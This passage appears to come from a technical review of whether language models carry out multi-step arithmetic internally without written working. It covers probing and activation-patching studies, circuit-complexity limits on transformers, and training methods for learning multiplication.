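Merin (2026) retested this claim on Qwen2.5-7B in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*. The problems have the form a = k + b, b = d₁ + d₂, with single digits and sometimes minus signs. In Kudo and colleagues' work, a probe could read b about 51% of the time and a about 18% of the time before the chain of thought began, compared with 95% to 100% during it. Merin's figures before the chain were 64% for b and 32% for a.

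A score of 64% is hard to interpret. The probe may have found b itself, but it may also have found traces of d₁ and d₂ and used them to estimate b. Merin therefore ran a causal test on problems that the model had answered correctly without writing any steps. These two problems illustrate it:

- a = 4 + b, b = 2 + 1. Here b is 3 and a is 7.
- a = 2 + b, b = 4 + 1. Here b is 5 and a is also 7.

If the model works out b at the end of b's equation and carries it forward, the hidden states that follow should contain the value 3. Replacing those states with the ones from the second problem should change the 3 to a 5 and the first problem's answer to 4 + 5 = 9, which is the answer to neither problem.

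Merin replaced the hidden states at all five tokens between the equation for b and the token just before the answer, in every layer. The answer changed as predicted in only 0.3% of 1,000 pairs. But when Merin replaced the hidden states at the digit that differed (the 2 in "2 + 1"), the answer changed as predicted in 90% of pairs.

The token before the answer therefore seems to collect the digits directly, rather than receiving only a value of b worked out earlier. The digits go on affecting the answer until about layer 23 of 28. Other researchers found something similar for bare sums in Llama 3 8B, where nearly all the calculation can happen at the last token. Merin's test can't show whether Merin's model does the two steps in order at the token before the answer or has memorised the answer for each combination of three small digits.

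In a second test, the two problems in each pair had the same k but different answers. Replacing the five tokens' states produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, so the model may sometimes carry a weak version of the answer, or of b together with k.

### What a probe can't prove

Merin also shows that a probe can miss information present in a model's hidden states. In four models, an ordinary probe at the end of a word problem identified a digit copied from the question at most 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Merin then made ten versions of each question, differing only in that digit, and compared the model's hidden states across them. A probe trained on the differences identified the digit at least 79% of the time on average.

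This objection applies less to Yu's experiment, because ordinary probes work much better when the problems differ only in their numbers. In Merin's tests on such problems, they identified both numbers in a bare sum at least 96% of the time.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country a given city is in. From layer 12 onwards, a probe at the last token of the question could read the country 92% to 100% of the time. But replacing the hidden state at that token with one from another question had no effect on the answer through layer 20. Replacing it at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in more than 80% of cases.

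In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on 800 three-digit additions, half of which it got wrong. Probes on the hidden states at the equals sign identified the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time, even though the model often wrote a different digit.

The probes probably weren't doing the addition themselves, because the digits of both numbers were readable at layer 5 but the correct sum became readable only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues think the hidden states contain partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probes use better than the model does.

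Probes found D, C and B in consecutive layers of Mistral, but this alone doesn't prove that the model used them to find A. The evidence for Lin and colleagues' first model is stronger because they changed its hidden states and measured the effect on the answer.

### Matching pieces of earlier calculations

Dziri and others argue in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of calculations from their training data, without learning a general procedure for combining them. On this view, a model might get 47 × 86 right because it has often seen 47 × 6 and 47 × 8, and fail on longer products because it has seen fewer of their pieces.

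GPT-4's sharp drop in accuracy between three-digit and four-digit products fits this explanation. There are 100 times as many pairs of four-digit numbers (81 million) as pairs of three-digit numbers (810,000), so the same number of training examples covers a much smaller share of them. But a model that knew the general procedure but made mistakes in carrying would also do worse on longer products.

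A better test is to keep the pieces out of the training data. Lin and colleagues did this by leaving out test chains whose openings had appeared in training, and their first model still got every chain of a familiar length right. That counts against the idea that transformers can only match long stretches of earlier calculations. The training data did include every possible single step, but any method has to reuse those, including a pupil's. The disagreement is about how the model joins the steps together, and their second model, which trained on shuffled equations, joined them in a way that worked for only some problems.

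### Planning before writing

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated training and test problems more strictly. They generated school-style word problems and sorted them into 23 groups by solution structure. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on 17 groups and tested it on the other six. Problems with 15 operations had at least 7 billion possible solution structures, far too many for the model to memorise.

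This model writes out its steps, so its scores don't measure how well it answers without written working. It solved 99% of problems of the lengths it had trained on and most of the longer ones, although its accuracy fell to around 80% on the hardest.

The model's solutions almost never included an unnecessary step. If X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the problem is to find Y, the shortest solution computes X and then Y, and skips E. To leave E out, the model has to trace the dependencies internally before it writes and determine that Y doesn't depend on E.

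Probes supported this. Before the model wrote its first step, they correctly predicted whether the solution would need a given quantity about 95% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the difficulty. Before the model had seen the question, they could also predict which quantities depended on which. When the model wrote an unnecessary step, the probe had usually classified that quantity as needed, so the mistake seems to have begun in the internal plan. This evidence is only correlational, and activation patching would be a stronger test.

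Ye and colleagues have therefore shown that a model can organise a long calculation without writing anything, but not that it can carry one out that way, because their model worked out the numbers as it wrote them.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much less planning in larger models. They studied Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on their 12 tasks. They used probes to predict each model's final answer from its hidden states as it wrote its chain of thought.

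One task was to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The models counted through the list in writing. With one digit left to count, the probes' predictions of the answer were still no better than chance, even though the whole list was in the prompt and looking one digit ahead would have been enough to know the answer. After the last digit, the predictions were right 94% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the other model.

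This doesn't prove that the models couldn't do the steps in advance, since a model gains little from doing so when it is about to write them out. But both models also scored close to chance on this task when they had to answer without a chain of thought, which suggests that they couldn't do the count internally.

On some other tasks, including general knowledge questions, the probes could partly predict the answer from the first few tokens of the chain. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a rough impression of the answer. On almost every task, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without a chain of thought, so the signal is unlikely to come from a calculation the model has already finished.

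The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Ye and colleagues looked for signs that a model knew which steps a solution needs, while Xu and colleagues looked mainly for signs that it knew the final answer. A model could know the steps in advance without knowing their results. But Xu and colleagues also found that the models usually couldn't predict how long their own reasoning would be, which they could have done with a complete list of steps. In that respect, the small, specially trained model seems to plan better than the larger ones.

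### Why special training makes a difference

The clearest cases of ordered or planned calculation come from models with special training, and there are several plausible reasons. In ordinary text, solutions to multi-step problems usually include the steps, so a model rarely has to do several of them before it writes. The premises also appear in many orders. A shortcut that works on most of these problems lowers the model's training error, even if it fails whenever a problem subtracts a variable.

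Research on chains of facts suggests the same. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning? (2025)* describes earlier work in which models learned to combine two facts internally only when their training included examples that combined facts, not just the separate facts. They also struggled to combine two facts that had appeared in different paragraphs of the training text.

The comparison between ordinary and specially trained models isn't perfectly fair. The models used by Lin and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues had small vocabularies and only one kind of problem to learn, and Yu's two models differed in size as well as training.

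More varied training can also weaken a shortcut. In further tests, Lin and colleagues gave shuffled chains to a larger GPT-2 model that had already been trained on ordinary text. On the hardest five-step chains, where every equation after the first subtracted a letter, it scored between 2% and 8%. Doubling the number of different chain structures in training raised this to about 25%, and using 500,000 structures for five-step chains raised it to between 44% and 47%. The researchers say that extra data doesn't fix the underlying problem, because it helped mainly on chains of the lengths the model had trained on. But a random guess would be right only 4% of the time, so by the end the model had learned to do something its original shortcut couldn't.

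## Does the limit come from the architecture or from training?

Lin and colleagues' model got better at chains with subtracted letters when trained on more varied data, without any change to the network. But training can't add layers, and the number of layers limits how many serial steps the model can do in one forward pass.

A model may fail at a calculation because no setting of its parameters would work, or because a good setting exists but training didn't find it. Researchers can use mathematical proofs to show what a network can compute. To find out what training achieves, they have to train the same network in different ways and compare the results.

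### Circuits with a fixed number of layers

The proofs compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple switches called gates. Each gate takes in bits (0s and 1s) and outputs one bit. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 4, for example, it outputs 1 for 110011 and 0 for 110001.

A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, so depth measures serial steps. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means the circuit for 1,000-digit numbers is no deeper than the circuit for ten-digit numbers. Polynomial size means the number of gates can grow with the input length *n*, but no faster than some fixed power of it, such as *n*² or *n*³.

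In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if its internal numbers have roughly log *n* bits of precision for an input of *n* tokens. That is enough to record a position in the text but not to pack the whole text into one number. They consider this precision realistic because models usually store each number in 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) proves the same limit for transformers with far more precision than is practical, so rounding alone doesn't explain the limit.

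The limit may come from the way transformers process all the positions in a text at the same time. This makes them very fast to train, but it leaves little room for long sequences of dependent steps.

The theorem applies to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve short examples of a problem outside TC0. It also covers only one forward pass, so it no longer applies once a model takes its own output as input, as it does after the first token of a long answer.

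### Multiplication fits within the limit

Multiplication is in TC0. This may seem surprising, since the schoolbook method passes carries along one column at a time, but a circuit can avoid doing so. For 47 × 86, it could work like this:

1. Find the four partial products at the same time: 42, 24, 56 and 32.
2. Add up each column without any carrying. The units total is 42, the tens total is 24 + 56 = 80 and the hundreds total is 32.
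3. Write the units and hundreds totals side by side, as 3242, and the tens total as 800.
4. Add the two numbers: 3242 + 800 = 4042.

The third stage works because each total has at most two digits, so the units and hundreds totals don't overlap. Longer numbers have bigger column totals and need a more elaborate version, but the number of stages stays the same.

The last stage still involves carries, but the circuit can find them all at once. In a sum of two numbers, a column receives a carry if the digits in some column to its right add up to 10 or more and the digits in every column in between add up to at least 9. In 3242 + 800, the thousands column receives a carry because the hundreds digits add up to 10. The circuit can check every possible starting column for every carry at the same time, so longer numbers need more gates but no more depth.

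*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) works out how wide a transformer with a fixed number of layers has to be to do this. Width means how many numbers each hidden state contains. The paper assumes that the model writes its answer one token at a time, with a few digits in each token, as real models do.

| Task | Width needed if precision grows with log *n* | Width needed at a fixed low precision |
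|---|---|---|
| Add two *n*-digit numbers | Constant | Grows as *n*² |
| Add many *n*-digit numbers | Constant | Grows faster than any polynomial |
| Multiply two *n*-digit numbers | Grows as *n*² | Grows faster than any polynomial |

For four-digit numbers, *n*² is 16, while hidden states usually contain thousands of numbers. The comparison is rough because the proof leaves out constant factors, but neither depth nor width looks like a serious obstacle to four-digit multiplication.

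Low numerical precision could be one cause of the limit. A neuron that stores only a few bits can't hold a large intermediate total, so the network has to spread the total over many neurons. Feng, Yang and colleagues tested small transformers and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that reduced precision did little harm when the models added two numbers, but much more when they multiplied numbers or added more than two. Companies often run models at reduced precision to save memory and time, which may be one reason Qwen3.5-397B's arithmetic scores depended on where it was hosted.

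### Nested expressions probably don't fit

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that expressions with brackets are harder for a network of fixed depth. They considered expressions that combine the four basic arithmetic operations in any arrangement of brackets. Like Lin and colleagues, they used remainders after division by a prime number so that each number fit in a single token.

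They proved that for any fixed number of layers, and any width that grows only polynomially, there is an expression length at which no transformer can get every expression right. The proof makes the same assumption about precision as Merrill and Sabharwal's, and also assumes that TC0 is smaller than another class, NC1.

NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has only two inputs but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most experts believe that NC1 is larger, though nobody has proved it. Evaluating expressions is at least as hard as any other problem in NC1, so if a transformer could do it at every length, the two classes would be the same.

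However, a logarithm grows very slowly. Multiplying out the nested expression (((3 + 8) × 5 − 9) × 2 + 7) × 4 − 6 lets it be evaluated in four serial steps, instead of the seven needed when working through it one operation at a time. By combining neighbouring operations in a similar way, a network could evaluate a chain of 1,000 additions, subtractions and multiplications in about 20 serial steps.

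So this theorem can't explain why most large models give wrong answers to most expressions with five to seven operations. Some of those expressions include division with rounding, which prevents much of the rearranging. But even in strict order, seven operations take only seven steps, and some of the models have more than 90 layers. Each operation may take several layers, which would leave fewer to spare, but the theorem doesn't give a number.

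Feng, Zhang and colleagues also proved that a transformer with only five layers can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes out its steps, because the total depth of its computation grows with the length of the working.

They then trained small transformers on expressions with four, five or six operations, using a million of each. Three-layer models that learned to write their steps got almost every answer right. Models that learned from the answers alone did much worse, even with five layers. Across this and three other tasks, their accuracy was mostly below 60%.

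Adding layers usually helped the direct-answer models, which fits the theory. But these models had only three to five layers, which may be too few for six operations even with perfect training. The experiment therefore doesn't show what limits a model with 60 layers.

### Extra tokens don't add depth

The filler tokens that improve some models' arithmetic scores let a model do more calculations in parallel but not more serial steps, as *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) explains.

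In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out exactly how much the extra positions can help a slightly idealised kind of transformer. With enough of them, a transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC0, but nothing outside it. To go further, the network has to run some of its layers repeatedly. If the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the input length, the network can also evaluate nested logical formulas, which are closely related to nested arithmetic.

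Extra tokens could in principle help with multiplication, since each could hold a different partial product, but the researchers report that attempts to benefit from them have had mixed results.

### One network, three kinds of training

Even if a network could multiply with the right parameters, training may not find them. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each meant to reduce the model's errors slightly. It can get stuck at a setting that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists.

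In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. They wrote every number backwards, so the models produced the units digit of the answer first, as in the schoolbook method.

| Layers | What the model learned from | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Questions and answers | About 1% |
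| 12 | Questions and answers | About 1% |
| 2 | Written steps, which the researchers gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 | Questions and answers, plus the running sum for each digit | 99% |

None of the models wrote any steps in the final test. Two layers were enough for near-perfect accuracy, so the first two-layer model must have failed because of its training rather than a lack of depth.

That model still got about 81% of individual digits right. It quickly learned the units, tens and leading digits, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four in between. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference. The 12-layer model got stuck in the same way.

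The digits it missed depend on the most information. For each column *k* of the answer, Bai and colleagues define a running sum:

*ĉₖ* = *sₖ* + *rₖ₋₁*

Here *sₖ* is the total of the column's partial products and *rₖ₋₁* is the carry from the column to its right. The last digit of *ĉₖ* goes into the answer, and the rest is the carry to the next column. In 47 × 86, the running sums *ĉₖ* are 42, 84 and 40.

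Each digit of the answer depends on every partial product in its own column and, through the carries, on those in all the columns to the right. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the units digit depends on one product, the tens digit on three and the hundreds digit on six. The four digits that the model never learned depend on between 10 and 16 products. The leading digit also depends on all 16, but the model writes it last, when the other digits are already in its input. By then, a rough estimate of the answer's size is probably enough.

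The researchers call this need to combine information from many positions a long-range dependency. To test whether the models had learned it, they changed one digit of a question at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. Some input digits that should have affected the middle digits of the answer had no effect on them in the model that had learned from questions and answers alone, but did affect them in the model that had learned from written steps.

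For the last model in the table, the researchers added a second task during training. From the outputs of two attention heads in the second layer, a simple formula had to predict the running sum at each digit. The training then tried to reduce

total error = error in the answer + *λ* × average of (predicted running sum − true running sum)²

where *λ* sets how much the extra task counts. With this help, the model learned the outer digits first and worked inwards until it had learned them all.

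This is strong evidence that the network was capable of multiplication and that ordinary training failed to find the solution. It doesn't show that a model can discover the method from answers alone, because the researchers provided the running sums, which are the intermediate results of long multiplication. They provided them as numbers for the network to represent internally instead of as text for it to write. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this fix works only for their task.

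### How the successful model stores partial products

Bai and colleagues then examined the two-layer model that had learned from written steps. They found that its first layer prepares partial products and stores them at different positions in the text, and its second layer retrieves those used for each digit.

In the first layer, each attention head concentrates on a pair of digits, one from each number. It combines their vectors into one, in a proportion that depends on how much attention each digit gets:

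output ≈ *α* × (vector for the first digit) + (1 − *α*) × (vector for the second digit)

The head's output falls in a different place for each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Later parts of the network can therefore identify the pair and find the product, although the head doesn't multiply the digits itself.

One of the paper's examples is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. To write the hundreds digit, which is 9, the model needs three partial products from the hundreds column and the carry from the tens. The table shows some of the positions the second layer gets them from.

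| Position in the text | What the first layer stores there | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Units digit of 5015 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Hundreds column |
| Hundreds digit of 5015 | 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 0 = 0 | Hundreds column |
| Units digit of the answer | 3 × 5 = 15 and 1 × 1 = 1 | Carry from the tens column |

The hundreds column adds up to 15 + 3 + 0 = 18. The tens column adds up to 16, so it carries 1. This brings the running sum to 19, so the hundreds digit is 9.

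This arrangement explains how two layers can handle a calculation with 16 partial products. The first layer can prepare many pairs in parallel, because no partial product depends on another. The model also writes its eight-digit answer in eight passes, and the positions of the digits already written give it more storage.

The main evidence is the attention patterns, which the researchers averaged over 1,000 problems and which show where the model could get each product. Probes also support the account, since they recovered the running sum far more accurately from this model's hidden states than from those of the model that failed. Blocking individual connections would test more directly whether the model depends on them.

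In its last layer, the successful model represents the ten digits as the corners of two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. This arrangement corresponds to dials with two, five and ten positions, like those Kantamneni and Tegmark found in larger models. The researchers saw no such obvious pattern in the model that failed.

### Ordinary training doesn't always fail

Some transformers do learn multiplication, although the title of Bai and colleagues' paper suggests that they can't. The best large language models now get almost all four-digit products right without written working. Nobody outside the companies that make these models knows exactly how the models learned to do this, but their training data probably included many worked solutions.

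Smaller models have also learned from questions and answers alone. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, list several results:

| Model | Parameters | Four-digit products | Five-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 29% | 1% |
| MathGLM-100M | 100 million | 80% | 56% |
| MathGLM-500M | 500 million | 90% | 60% |
| MathGLM-2B | 2 billion | 95% | 90% |

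GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, like the larger of Bai and colleagues' models, but it scored 29% while theirs scored 1%. It had already been trained on ordinary text, and it then trained on 808,000 multiplication problems, ten times as many as theirs. The extra data, the earlier training or both may have helped.

Bai and colleagues say that scaling doesn't help and describe the 2-billion-parameter model's 95% score as a plateau, but their evidence covers only two model sizes. A score of 95% leaves room for improvement, but it is hardly the same kind of failure as a score of 1%.

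The choice of training problems seems to matter as much as model size. The MathGLM models were trained on both shorter and longer numbers, while Bai and colleagues used only four-digit ones. Deng, Choi and Shieber report that Shen and others taught even GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by mixing lengths. Short problems may help because their answers depend on only a few partial products, so the model can learn them first and build on them to learn the difficult middle digits of longer problems.

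So these failures reflect a particular training setup, with a small model, a limited number of examples and numbers of only one length. They don't show that a model has to see written steps before it can learn to multiply.

### Removing the written steps gradually

The method that gave Bai and colleagues' model its perfect score comes from Deng, Choi and Shieber. They train a model to write out its steps, then remove a few tokens from the beginning of the working and train it again. They repeat this until the model has to write the answer straight after the question.

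The table shows the procedure for 12 × 34 = 408. The steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, and all the digits are in reverse order.

| Stage | Working that the model learns to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | None | 8 0 4 |

At each stage the model has to make up for only a little missing working. If it can already find the 8 internally, it can then learn to do without the 4.

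With this method, GPT-2 Small could multiply much longer numbers.

| Training for GPT-2 Small | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Written steps, kept in the final test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The written solution to a nine-digit multiplication is typically 246 tokens long, and the model learned to answer without writing any of it. It had only 12 layers, so it can't have performed a separate serial step for each of those tokens in one pass. It may have calculated many partial products in parallel, and it could spread the rest of the work over the 18 or so passes it needed to write the answer.

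At 11 digits, the model couldn't learn to drop all its steps, although it still scored over 70% when it kept some of them. Each model was also trained and tested on numbers of a single length, so these scores don't show that it learned a method that would work for longer numbers.

Success also depended on the details of training. Removing eight tokens at a time worked for seven-digit numbers, but removing 16 did not. Removing tokens from the end of the working gave much worse results than removing them from the beginning. Deng, Choi and Shieber think this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, and the model has only a few positions left in which to do them. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, yet one model learned to multiply and the other failed. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about what a network can learn.

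### Word problems improve less

Deng, Choi and Shieber used the same method on GSM8K, with 378,000 training problems. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between direct answers and written steps the method closed.

| Model | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
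| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Mistral scored 51%, while GPT-4, a much larger model, scored 44% without written steps or special training. Training can therefore raise direct-answer scores on word problems. But the same method left much of the gap open on these problems, after closing nearly all of it in multiplication.

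A likely reason for the difference is that multiplications of a given size all follow the same steps, while each word problem needs its own. A network can learn fixed connections between the digits of a product, as Bai and colleagues' model did, but for a word problem it has to work out which numbers to combine. The length of the working can't explain the difference, because the written solutions to these word problems typically had about 24 tokens, a tenth of the length of the working for a nine-digit multiplication.

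The length of the answer may matter as well. A typical GSM8K answer takes only two tokens, so the model has to do almost all the computation before it writes the first one. In a nine-digit multiplication, the model gets many more passes and starts with the units digit, which is the easiest. The limit on serial steps in a single pass may therefore be a bigger obstacle in word problems than in multiplication, even though word problems involve much simpler calculations.

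What a model learns this way can also be fragile. Yu tested a version of Mistral 7B that had learned this way, and it mostly failed when the equations came in reverse order.

### Does writing numbers in a line create the difficulty?

Wei (2026) rejects the explanation that multiplication is hard because of long-range dependencies. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, a reply that appeared in March, he points out that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring digits and a carry. On his account, the dependencies become long only when someone writes both numbers on a single line and asks a transformer for the product.

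To show this, he arranges the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid. Each partial product is 0 or 1. At every step, the products move diagonally towards the first column, where each row stands for a place value (ones, twos, fours and so on). Any cell in that column holding 2 or more passes a carry to the next row. Each cell needs information only from its neighbours.

For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, the grid starts with four partial products of 1. The table follows the first column.

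| | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with two products still in the second column | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1: the other two products arrive | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 2: the twos pass on a carry | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Step 3: the fours pass on a carry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result is 1001, which is 9 in binary.

Wei trained a network with only 321 parameters to carry out one such step, then applied it repeatedly. The network learned from numbers of two to six bits and got every test product right at every length he tried, up to 4,096 bits. This is strong evidence that the rule is simple and that a network can learn it in a form that works for much longer numbers.

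Wei's result is weaker evidence about language models, because his network had a much easier task. The grid already contained every partial product, so the network never had to find pairs of digits and multiply them, as the first layer does in Bai and colleagues' model. During training, Wei also showed the network random stages of the calculation along with the correct next step, so it didn't have to discover the method from finished answers. This is even more detailed help than the running sums.

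His network can also take as many steps as it needs. It takes about *n* + 2 steps for *n*-bit numbers, or 4,106 for the longest. That is more than 40 times the number of layers in Qwen3-235B. A language model answering in one pass couldn't follow this procedure for such long numbers, although it could use a more parallel method.

Many language models have more than enough layers for the procedure to handle four-digit decimal numbers, which need at most 14 bits and would take about 16 steps. But an ordinary transformer has different parameters in each layer, so it would have to learn the same rule separately in every one, while Wei's network learns it once and reuses it.

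The disagreement with Bai and colleagues is therefore narrower than it seems. Wei accepts that the long-range dependency is real for a transformer that reads numbers in a line, as language models do. He argues that the dependency comes from reading numbers this way, not from multiplication itself. Both explanations allow that a network could multiply if it learned differently.

He also gave the grid to small transformers with two layers and about 6,600 parameters. They learned to predict a single step perfectly, but even with this better layout, their accuracy fell to zero when he applied them repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training.
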